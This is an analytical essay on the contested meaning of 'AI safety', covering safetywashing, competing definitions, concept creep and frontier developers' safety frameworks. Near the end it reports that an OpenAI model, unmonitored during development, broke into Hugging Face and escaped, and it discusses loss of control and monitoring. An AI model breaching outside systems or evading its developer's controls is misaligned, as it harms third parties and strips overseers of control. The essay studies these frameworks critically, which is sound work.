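Some members of the community suspected deception as well as drift in the word's meaning. On 1 July 2022, *Safetywashing* (Scholl 2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, proposed its title as a word for this deception, modelled on "greenwashing". Its opening example was the oil company Chevron, which spends far more on advertising its two-acre butterfly preserve than on maintaining it. Scholl feared that as alignment attracted money and attention, more people would misleadingly present their projects as helping with it. The post's one AI example was a company that wanted to train models to operate every available software interface and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl admitted knowing the company's plans only from its website.

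Scholl did not invent the term. Scholl had searched before writing and found little, but a reader commented on *Safetywashing* that "safety-washing" had been common in conversations about AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack. People working on bias and fairness apparently used the word before catastrophic-risk researchers used it against companies, presumably to criticize different targets.

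A longer post on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023 warned that the public and the researchers themselves would become confused about what matters. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many of its members work on extinction risk.) People might mistakenly work for harmful companies or fund them. A false sense of security would weaken other preparations, and a company that could get credit for safety with little effort would have less reason to reduce the danger. The tactics the post listed included using "safety" to mean that a model is unbiased and not hateful.

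A commenter objected to that item with the example of a researcher who has looked at the extinction arguments, finds them flimsy, and works on preventing faulty medical diagnoses by AI. This person is making AI safer, but could be accused of safetywashing for saying so. The objection is right. A disagreement about priorities isn't enough to support the charge, and the accuser has to show that the work does little for the kind of safety the speaker led people to expect. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) later used the word in a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability.

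### Money, staff and allies

The best study of the AI safety community gives little sign that the shared word diverts resources from work on extinction to work on content. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how the community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It describes how the group's ideas moved into the mainstream with the help of large donations, including from a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose exchange went bankrupt in 2022. In the podcast, Ahmed speaks of hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropy and of National Science Foundation grant pools of around $20 million. These donors knew that the safety work they were funding was about extreme risks.

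Ahmed is openly critical of the community, and the study deliberately leaves out parallel groups such as AI ethics researchers, so it cannot show whether one group gained funding at another's expense. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers make the opposite charge, that talk of extinction draws funding and regulators' attention away from present harms. They also report that some on the other side dispute any imbalance. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, likewise call for attention to shift from the worst imaginable outcomes to how AI is embedded in society.

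The clearest known shortfall in resources for safety inside a company had a cause other than the word's dilution. *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on superintelligent AI with Sutskever, resigned in 2024 and accused the company of breaking a promise to give the team 20% of its computing power. That accusation would stand whatever the company meant by "safety". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described the dispute as one between people who wanted resources for safety and people interested in profits. Nobody in that account wanted the computing power for fairness work such as fair lending. Albergotti reports that Google moved 90% of a responsible-innovation team into trust and safety, but that was an ethics group.

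Staff may also leave work on extinction risk to build more powerful AI. Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence*, decides to reduce the risks, joins a technology company to build language models, and reads safety papers in her spare time. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022) compares this to a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace belong to one "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties. If staff do move this way, using "safety" for both safety research and product development could do more damage than using it for both extinction and bias.

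Sharing the word has also brought in supporters. Krueger considers the 2015 broadening a partial success, and recalls that a fellow research director at the British institute accepted the label "AI safety researcher" but not the existential version. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) warns that tying the field to extinction could exclude willing researchers and create resistance among people who doubt the predictions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. Their sample favours that result, because they searched for any AI paper with words like "safe", "robust" or "align" and did not cover forums such as LessWrong, but it still shows how many potential allies there are. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the extinction-focused community raised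 the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn public anxiety into political action.

However, sharing the word with other causes can also attract those causes' opponents. A participant in a White House advisory meeting told Albergotti about a worry that work against bioweapons would suffer if "AI safety" came to mean what conservatives call "woke AI". Krueger says this has since happened, and that the Trump administration and technology interests have used the association to dismiss fears of both unemployment and extinction. Some groups have switched to the term "AI security". Krueger is unsure how well the tactic worked. On balance, the evidence supports Yudkowsky's fear of political contamination better than the idea that bias research has taken money from extinction research.

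### A narrow meaning of their own

The catastrophic meaning of "safety" is also narrower than the ordinary one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call it the "Catastrophic Conception" and argue against any sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and other risks. Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that discrimination by police software is not a safety issue for the people it affects. GZERO Media asks whether a system from Sutskever's project would still be safe if it perpetuated racial bias or deceived its users, and by the dictionary definition it plainly would not be.

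Wang shows how much the meaning of safety can differ between policies. The White House blueprint treated discrimination as a safety problem, while SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang adds that people who talk of saving humanity treat everyone as a single potential victim, and so leave out the question "safety for whom?"

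Catastrophic-risk researchers can answer that extinction would kill the borrower and the lonely chatbot user too, which is a good reason to work on it first. But that doesn't make an unfair loan or a chatbot that feeds a delusion safe. Yudkowsky's argument that different problems deserve different names also applies to extinction, and the community already has an accurate name for that problem, "existential safety". A company that uses "safety" to mean only preventing extinction would mislead the chatbot user as badly as one that uses it to mean good manners, because weeks of polite replies can feed a delusion without threatening humanity.

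## The view that all harms count, and the argument that the word has widened

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini want a single name for all the problems that Yudkowsky wanted to name separately. They think leaving bias or privacy out of the field does practical damage, because a field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, who gets grants and which experts politicians listen to. Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York argue that the word "safety" has already stretched to cover injustice, low mood and human extinction. The two pairs published in the same year and seem to disagree about the facts, since there should be little need to widen the meaning if it has already widened that much.

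### Three definitions of a field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose the *Safety Conception*, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". The definition sets no minimum severity and does not list which causes count. Because it includes development, it also covers harm that occurs before release, such as harm to the workers who process training data.

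This defines a field of research. It doesn't specify when a model is safe or how much risk to tolerate. A company could fully accept the definition, fund research on all sorts of harm, and still test its models before release only for whether they can help with biological weapons.

The Safety Conception has two rivals. Under the *Catastrophic Conception*, AI safety is exclusively or primarily about catastrophic harms from future AI systems. Under the *Engineering Conception*, work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. The Safety Conception would include both a fault tree for a loan-scoring model and a philosophical argument that intelligent machines would seek power, whereas the Catastrophic Conception would exclude the fault tree and the Engineering Conception would exclude the argument.

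It is less clear that anyone holds the Engineering Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish it from the weaker claim that AI developers should learn from safety engineers, which they are not arguing against. But their main example, a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, recommends an approach "inspired by" system safety, which does not rule out other approaches. The engineers who accuse AI companies of emptying engineering terms of their meaning could welcome philosophers into the field without contradicting themselves.

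Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that even a definition this wide doesn't cover all ethical work on AI, because much of that work isn't about preventing harm. For example, someone may ask whether a government has the right to let software make a decision at all, however good the decision, or think that a rejected applicant deserves an explanation even if it changes nothing. In the lending case, a project to make the model treat equally creditworthy groups equally would be AI safety, but a project to find out whether anyone can measure "fairness" might not be, since researchers trying to prevent an outcome normally assume that it is harmful and that people can tell when it has happened.

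### What researchers profess and what they do

Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger to explain how people can endorse a wide definition and ignore it. A group's *manifest* concept is the one its members think they are applying, and its *operative* concept is the one that determines how they sort actual cases. Suppose a library bans food. Its staff would say that food means anything edible, but they only stop people carrying hot meals. A biscuit then falls under their manifest concept of food but not their operative one.

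Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the manifest concept among AI safety researchers is something close to the Safety Conception, while the operative concept is narrower. As evidence of the manifest concept, they cite Wikipedia's entry, which defined the field as preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences", and the US AI Safety Institute, which said it existed to help understand and mitigate the risks of advanced AI. As evidence of the operative concept, they cite the welcome page of the AI Alignment Forum, a technical discussion site, which gives the danger from powerful misaligned AI as the main reason the site exists. They also cite a 2022 guide to the field that used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably.

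Most of the evidence for the operative concept also consists of people describing their field. A mission statement is good evidence of a manifest concept, but finding the operative one requires watching what researchers do with borderline work: whose papers they accept, whom they hire, and whom they write with.

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller looked at the last of these in December 2025, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. From 102,329 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept any that matched at least one of 114 keywords typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", or 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442. They labelled a paper "pure" safety or ethics if it matched keywords from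 only one field, and "mixed" if it matched keywords from both. The two pure groups made up about 45% and 46% of the papers, and only 9.5% were mixed. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors in the same way, based on their papers, and linked any two who had written a paper together, leaving out people with a single paper in the collection.

Their main result is that 83.1% of these links joined authors from the same camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. The total is higher than both because each link between the camps lowers both camps' figures but counts only once in the total. For example, if 1,000 links between pairs of safety authors are 73.5% of all safety authors' links, about 361 links cross between the camps. If those 361 are the remaining 31.8% of ethics authors' links, there are about 773 links between pairs of ethics authors. That makes 1,773 same-camp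 links out of 2,134, or 83.1%.

The sum also comes out exactly right without any links for mixed authors, who make up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned each to the nearer camp. Neither choice fits their statement that more than four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on one side. The labels also inflate the result, because each paper's score goes to all its authors, so people who write together tend to get the same label even if they have nothing against the other field. Roytburg and Miller checked their figures by shuffling the labels at random, but that cannot remove this effect.

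Their other measurements suggest a milder separation. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels. But the same chains connected only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs, so ethics researchers were slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from their own. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, but this reliance on a few people was nearly as high, at 52.9%, with shuffled labels.

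On this evidence, few papers combine the two vocabularies, but about half of the people who publish repeatedly have used both. This gives Harding and Kirk-Giannini some support, though less than the headline number alone would.

### Whether the wide definition unifies the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use *conceptual engineering*, which asks what concept it would be best to have, given what people need it for. They do not claim to report how people use the term. They think a concept of AI safety should serve two purposes. It should explain what makes the field's typical projects part of one field, and it should help reduce the harm that AI does.

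Philosophical work on why machines might seek power has little in common with statistical work on spotting unusual inputs, except that both aim to prevent harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception explains less of the field, its critics argue, because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models and does not depend on the size of the harm. Language models, for example, produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained both. Some catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar harms, so researchers who study misinformation in one election are studying part of how a country might permanently lose its democracy.

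This is a good argument against separating the two kinds of research, but a weaker one for sorting projects by their aims. Two teams might run the same experiment on making an image classifier cope with blurred pictures, one to protect pedestrians and the other to sell more cameras. Under the Safety Conception, only the first team is doing AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to the same feature in the Catastrophic Conception, which can count two papers with similar experiments differently because only one connects its results to future systems. They call this gatekeeping. Their own definition includes far more research, but it still excludes some, and whether a project qualifies still depends on what researchers say about their motives.

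The Safety Conception could also let a company relabel much of its ordinary product research as safety research, because nearly any gain in a model's accuracy prevents some harm to someone. Fearnley and Habli mention this danger, citing Ren and colleagues on safetywashing. A defender of the conception can reply that only a project's real aim counts. That is right in principle, but outsiders would have a hard time checking what the real aim is.

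Harding and Kirk-Giannini also claim that no narrower definition could do better at unifying the field. They infer this from the failures of two rival definitions, which isn't enough to establish it. "Preventing harm that nobody intended" is narrower than their definition, and it unifies the cleaning robot's accidents, power-seeking machines and the detection of unusual inputs fairly well. It leaves out the pathogen case, where somebody does intend the harm. Whether that omission is too serious depends on whether work on misuse is a typical part of the field, and one would have to settle that before using the test of unity to choose between definitions.

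### Whether it would reduce harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the Safe Scenario, researchers rank projects by how much harm they expect each to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. The Catastrophic Scenario is the same, except that only catastrophic harms from future systems count. In the Engineering Scenario, every harm counts, but projects must use recognizable engineering methods. Both restrictions exclude some useful projects before anyone has compared them with the rest.

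They add several reasons to expect the Catastrophic Scenario in particular to go badly. Research is much easier to do and to check when it studies systems that already exist. Researchers with broad knowledge of how technology affects society may also have ideas about the largest risks. And if "safety" refers only to future catastrophes, developers can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

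Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that work on catastrophes would lose priority in the Safe Scenario, which might make everyone less safe. They reply that this work would lose only its *automatic* priority, and would still come first if it prevents the most harm. They suspect that it doesn't prevent the most harm, but they give no estimate.

An estimate would be hard to give. Suppose one project would almost certainly prevent 5,000 deaths from faulty medical AI, and another would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the second project saves 8,000 lives on average and should come first. But if it lowers the chance by only one in ten million, the average falls to 800 and the project should come second. Nobody has an experiment that could show which figure is right. So a community that ranks projects purely on merit would need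 to answer the same question that divided the researchers.

A deeper problem is that the Safe Scenario is better by definition, because a community that picks the projects likely to prevent the most harm will do better than one that picks under an extra restriction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini need to show that adopting the wide definition would create such a community. It might instead create one that favours quick, measurable results and neglects rare disasters because they are so hard to measure. A town's firefighters and food inspectors both prevent harm, but the town would not obviously be safer if they competed for a single budget.

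The argument is much more convincing when it concerns who gets consulted. If a minister convenes an AI safety panel and the organizers consider depression among chatbot users an "ethics" topic, the panel may include nobody who knows anything about it. The narrow meaning of "safety" would be causing that gap, and a wider one would help.

They therefore recommend that conferences and journals publish research on social and catastrophic harms side by side, that funders stop expecting every applicant to mention catastrophe, and that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. The advice to companies is the riskiest. A merged team might take all harms seriously, but a company could also use the merger as an excuse to get rid of the smaller team.

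### Democracy, present harms and noisy data

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had made a shorter and more political case in the journal *Science* in 2023. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, summarizes the piece as opposing a narrowly technical approach and calling for "sociotechnical" AI safety, which examines a system together with the society around it. In the passage that Albergotti quotes, Lazar and Nelson warned that people use unchecked digital technologies to gain power and money, and that human rights, social justice and democracy suffer as a result. They concluded that AI safety must include "understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too".

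Lazar and Nelson's view goes further than the Safety Conception in one respect. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, citing Lazar's earlier work, say that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm. If a company's AI ran a country's courts quickly and fairly but nobody had voted for it, it would be hard to point to a victim. Lazar and Nelson would presumably still see a risk to democracy, and therefore a safety problem.

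Lazar also co-organized a meeting in November 2023 to get AI safety researchers talking with people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports on the meeting.

Some people who want a sociotechnical approach would still give some harms more weight than others. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on the American campaigner Ralph Nader's criticism of the car industry (AUC is a common measure of a classifier's accuracy). It argues that AI safety ought to focus on real harms happening now, which fall disproportionately on marginalized communities. This may be defensible as a rule for setting priorities, but as a definition of safety it would exclude future harms, just as the Catastrophic Conception mistakenly excludes present ones.

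Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh based their call for a pluralistic conception of AI safety on their review of published papers, in which noisy data was the largest topic. The smallest of their eight risk categories, "undesirable behavior", included the papers on superintelligence and human extinction. They concluded that most of the field looks like a continuation of ordinary technological safety work, with clear parallels in aviation and nuclear power.

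The variety of work that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found counts against the view that AI safety research is all about extinction. It has little bearing on whether bias belongs in the field, because their search terms could miss a study of unfair loans. Their review also excluded papers specific to one application, which many studies of lending or hiring would be. The variety they found is therefore mostly in engineering problems, and that isn't enough to support Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument.

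### How the meaning crept

Fearnley and Habli examine how the meaning of "safety" has changed rather than how the word should be used. They draw on *concept creep*, a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. Creep is *vertical* when a concept extends to milder cases and *horizontal* when it extends to new kinds of case. In the 1970s researchers used "bullying" for aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and directed at someone weaker. They later included single or unintended acts, which is vertical creep, and the behaviour of adults at work and online, which is horizontal.

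A claim that the meaning of "safety" has widened needs a starting definition. Fearnley and Habli use the engineers' definition, which covers only harm to health, property and the environment. They choose it because much AI safety work borrows engineers' methods, the definition appears in industrial standards that regulators recognize, and engineers broadly agree on what it means.

From there they find horizontal creep in two directions, towards existential risk and towards injustice that runs through whole institutions. As an example of the second, the British government's AI Safety Institute counted a system's influence on democracy, its biased outputs and "systemic discrimination" among the properties relevant to safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, went further and included poor labour practices at AI companies' suppliers.

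Calling existential risk a new kind of harm is puzzling, since death is plainly a harm to health and extinction is the death of everyone. Fearnley and Habli answer that the worry also covers humanity's loss of control over its own future, which could happen to people in perfect health. That justifies calling permanent disempowerment a new kind of harm. Extinction looks more like creep upwards, to more severe cases, and their scheme has no name for that.

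Vertical creep has lowered the threshold for harm to health. Engineers already counted trauma, and even the mental overload of a pilot facing a cluttered display. AI researchers now also count anxiety, low mood and compulsive use of an app. Fearnley and Habli think the technology itself explains much of this change, because a chatbot, unlike a valve, can adapt to one person's weaknesses. They add that much of the concern is for vulnerable users, for whom effects that are mild in most people may be serious.

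One of their supporting figures needs correcting. They write that a study found mental deterioration in over 34.4% of "participants" who regularly talked to character-based chatbots, but the study had no human participants. In *EmoAgent*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o play patients with depression, delusions or psychosis and hold ten-round conversations with characters such as the Joker on the platform Character.AI. The simulated patients filled in psychological questionnaires before and after. Depression scores rose after 34.4% of 96 conversations, all in one of two chat styles, and a rise of even one point on a 27-point scale counted. This was the lowest of six averages. The averages for delusions were above 90%, which may reflect how GPT-4o plays a patient as much as what chatbots do to people. The results are a reason to study real users, but the study did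 not measure how often real users get worse.

The mistake does not undermine the claim about meaning, since researchers can widen a word based on weak evidence. A more serious problem is that no single concept may have widened at all. Haslam's example follows researchers in one tradition as they changed their view of bullying. Fearnley and Habli compare one tradition's definition with what other people now say about AI, and they acknowledge in a footnote that some of the change comes from this move between fields. The extinction-focused community never held the engineers' definition and then widened it. Nelson says that work on safe algorithms was broad from the beginning. Some of the apparent concept creep probably comes from new people using the word with their own meanings.

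Fearnley and Habli see benefits in the expansion. People who manage risk have to consider more of the ways a system can do damage, and how those might interact. Writers of safety cases can no longer assume that "harm" means physical injury, so they have to say which harms they mean, why those matter and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. This seems right as a hope, but Fearnley and Habli point to early attempts rather than a product that became safer as a result.

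The problems Fearnley and Habli describe are conflict and vagueness. After the British summit of 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli warn that the word may become useless in practice if everything is a safety issue, but that a definition that keeps to the engineering tradition would miss many of the real harms of advanced AI. They advise everyone to be explicit about which meaning they are using, a modest step that a company could take immediately with almost no effort.

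### Wide talk and narrow rules

Whether a given meaning counts as wide or narrow depends on where one starts, as a few examples make clear.

| Starting point | Unfair loans | Mild distress | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | always included | always included | always included |
| Safety engineering | added later | added later | added later |
| Extinction-focused community, around 2015 | added later | added later | there from the start |

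Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that recent discussion of AI safety has *narrowed* to existential risk, after decades of work on reliable systems. Fearnley and Habli quote them but list the rise of existential risk as an *expansion*. They may both be correct, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are describing what gets attention, while Fearnley and Habli are describing what the word "safety" can cover.

In the larger disagreement, too, the two sides are concerned with different things. Fearnley and Habli mostly study what people say about safety, and that has certainly become broad. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, broadly defines safety as the absence of harm to people or the environment from a system's outcomes. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* observes that influential reports often treat safety as managing the full range of risks from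 advanced AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are concerned with the concept people use to judge cases, which can stay the same even as people talk about safety more broadly.

Companies offer the clearest examples of the gap between the concept of safety people profess and the one they act on. Suppose a developer's website promises AI that is safe for everyone, but under its frontier safety framework only risks from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control can stop a release. The website suggests a much wider idea of safety than the framework does. In Haslanger's terms, the website gives the manifest concept, and the framework is much better evidence of the operative one.

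*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how research on race fits into AI safety, notes that the *International AI Safety Report* groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which is wider than what developers' frameworks cover. The study adopts the developers' narrower meaning because it "governs which risks trigger action in corporate frameworks". It adds that it is not asking whether race "really" belongs to safety. This is useful because one can report that a narrow definition is in force without approving of it.

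*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that the frameworks, and the laws built on them, are closer to security than to safety. Safety in the sense of Guide 51 depends on how much risk a society will tolerate from the whole system, while security depends on a policy that the system's owner writes and on whether anyone gets past it. A framework in which the developer sets the limits and enforces them fits security better. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which had once listed systemic discrimination among its concerns, the AI Security Institute, with a focus on national security and crime.

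Such rules still have value, despite the label. *The Conscience Fallacy* accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower real risk, and a developer who does this well makes the pathogen case less likely. But the restriction does not protect the borrower in the lending case, however broadly the developer talks about safety elsewhere.

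## The frontier developers' case for a limited definition

The companies that wrote frontier safety frameworks deliberately limited them to a few harms. If a developer promises only that its next model will be safe, nobody can check that promise, because the developer hasn't said which harms count or how likely they're allowed to be. If it instead promises not to release any model that can teach a novice to make a nerve agent until it has safeguards that prevent this, outsiders can ask which test it ran, what the model scored and how well the safeguards held up. They can also catch the developer breaking this promise, which gives the developer a reason to keep it.

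The best argument for a limited definition is that it focuses attention on severe risks that can be measured. The people who approve a launch have limited time, and reviewing rude jokes leaves them less time for viruses. OpenAI makes this argument only in pieces. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits close tracking to dangers the company can measure, and sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

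Some evidence suggests that specific promises are easier to check. Anthropic's public list of changes to its framework (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of the framework's first year. In it, the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The delay could be identified because the company had committed to a specific deadline, which a general promise to be safe would not include.

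### From a danger to a decision

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI's is worth following in detail because it spells out each step. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI still used it that summer to judge Astra, then its most capable forthcoming model.

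The first step is to choose the dangers. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates passes five tests:

1. *Plausible*: someone can trace a path from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: tests can show how close a model is to having the capability.
3. *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. *Net new*: nobody could have caused the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
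5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Three categories pass. They are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research until people can no longer supervise it properly. Nuclear weapons are among five further areas that OpenAI only researches. The company explains that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, so the demand for measurability keeps out a danger that no one would call minor. (OpenAI still trains its models to refuse such requests and tests whether they do.)

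OpenAI sets capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than 2021 tools would have. It reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can run the whole process from design to synthesis without a human.

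Staff then test a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. The biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent. OpenAI decides in advance what score will count as a warning, and treats any result as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and can ask for deeper study, such as an experiment in a biology laboratory.

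If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways it could lead to severe harm and match each to a safeguard. To guard against malicious users, they might train the model to refuse, monitor its use, or limit access to people they trust. To guard against the model causing harm on its own, they might restrict its permissions or have other systems watch what it does. A model with High capability must have adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability must also have them during development. OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified the safeguards required.

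Finally, the committee decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who can reject it under the oversight of a board committee.

OpenAI applied this process to Astra in public. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

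A general promise of safety sets no threshold for test scores, so it seems unlikely to lead to an announcement like that of 7 August. However, the framework doesn't fully explain the pauses. OpenAI gave a second reason for slowing down, which was that one of its models had just broken into Hugging Face.

### How much harm the companies have in mind

OpenAI's second definition, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The framework explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves legal definitions to separate documents.

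Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework, all in their 2025 versions, differ again.

| Document | How much harm | Which dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | no figure; threats to humanity or to global systems | chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research |
| OpenAI's own framework, April 2025 | thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
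| OpenAI's legal framework, May 2026 | over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | cyberattacks, weapons including nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "severe", with no figure | weapons including nuclear ones, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
| Meta, 2025 | "catastrophic", with no figure | chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, including fraud on a large scale |
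| xAI, August 2025 | over 100 deaths or $1 billion | weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm more narrowly than its legal document does. An attack that killed 500 people would be ten times over the legal document's cut-off but too small to meet the framework's definition. OpenAI says the two may differ because the legal document follows the law and the framework follows the company's own practice. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless calls the framework the "foundation" of the pair.

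The figures probably matter less than they seem to. OpenAI uses them to choose which dangers to track, and once it has built a filter against nerve agents, the filter works just as well against a plot that would kill twenty people. The list of dangers matters more. If a danger is not on it, the framework sets no threshold for that danger and cannot delay a release because of it.

### The four cases under OpenAI's framework

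The pathogen case is what the framework is for. It passes all five tests, and the High threshold describes it almost exactly.

The lending case doesn't meet several of the criteria. It causes no deaths, and the harm isn't net new because banks could treat equally creditworthy applicants unequally long before 2021. OpenAI says it studies how to prevent bias in its products, but the study it links to tests whether a chatbot treats its own users differently, for example because of their names. The borrower isn't a user and may never see the model that scored her.

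A single death in the conversation case falls far below the severity cut-off. But if a chatbot has a billion users and gravely harms one in every 100,000, it harms 10,000 people, which is enough to count as "thousands". The danger would probably still fail the last test, because the injuries would happen one at a time over months and the company could prevent more of them by changing the model. The test makes sense if the aim is to find dangers that leave no time to respond before the damage is done. It also allows the framework to exclude a large harm because someone could fix it, whether or not anyone does.

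Persuasion was the closest category OpenAI once tracked to the harm of a chatbot agreeing a little too readily with a lonely person. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products to manipulate political views, and investigations of misuse. It adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that a problem can need a response from both society and OpenAI. The objection is right, since the same is true of pandemics, which OpenAI does track. Even the legal framework, which brings manipulation back, mainly covers influence operations and election interference, and the overly agreeable chatbot fits neither category.

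The agent case is harder to classify. Cyberattacks are a tracked category, and the framework covers important agents that only OpenAI's staff use. But it covers a model still in development only if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The framework therefore covered this kind of danger but did not ensure that anyone was monitoring the model. OpenAI now says it needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The case also fits the legal framework's idea of loss of control, which includes a model evading its developer's controls.

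### Whether a narrow promise can be tested

The developers' case depends on outsiders being able to test a narrow promise. This is truer of the thresholds than of the safeguards. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch calls the 2025 version better than the old one but complains that it generally sets no level of assurance for safeguards, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The engineers in the earlier tank example knew their valve could fail on at most one demand in 500. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" contains no such figure, so the company can say it has kept its promise whenever its own committee is satisfied.

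OpenAI has since moved some way towards the engineers' position. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because the way new abilities emerge in AI models makes it hard to argue for safety as rigorously as in aviation.

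Anthropic concedes that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or what would make such a model safe. It therefore recommends in its framework that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and admits that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good one. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating research, and that the judgement was more subjective than the company would like.

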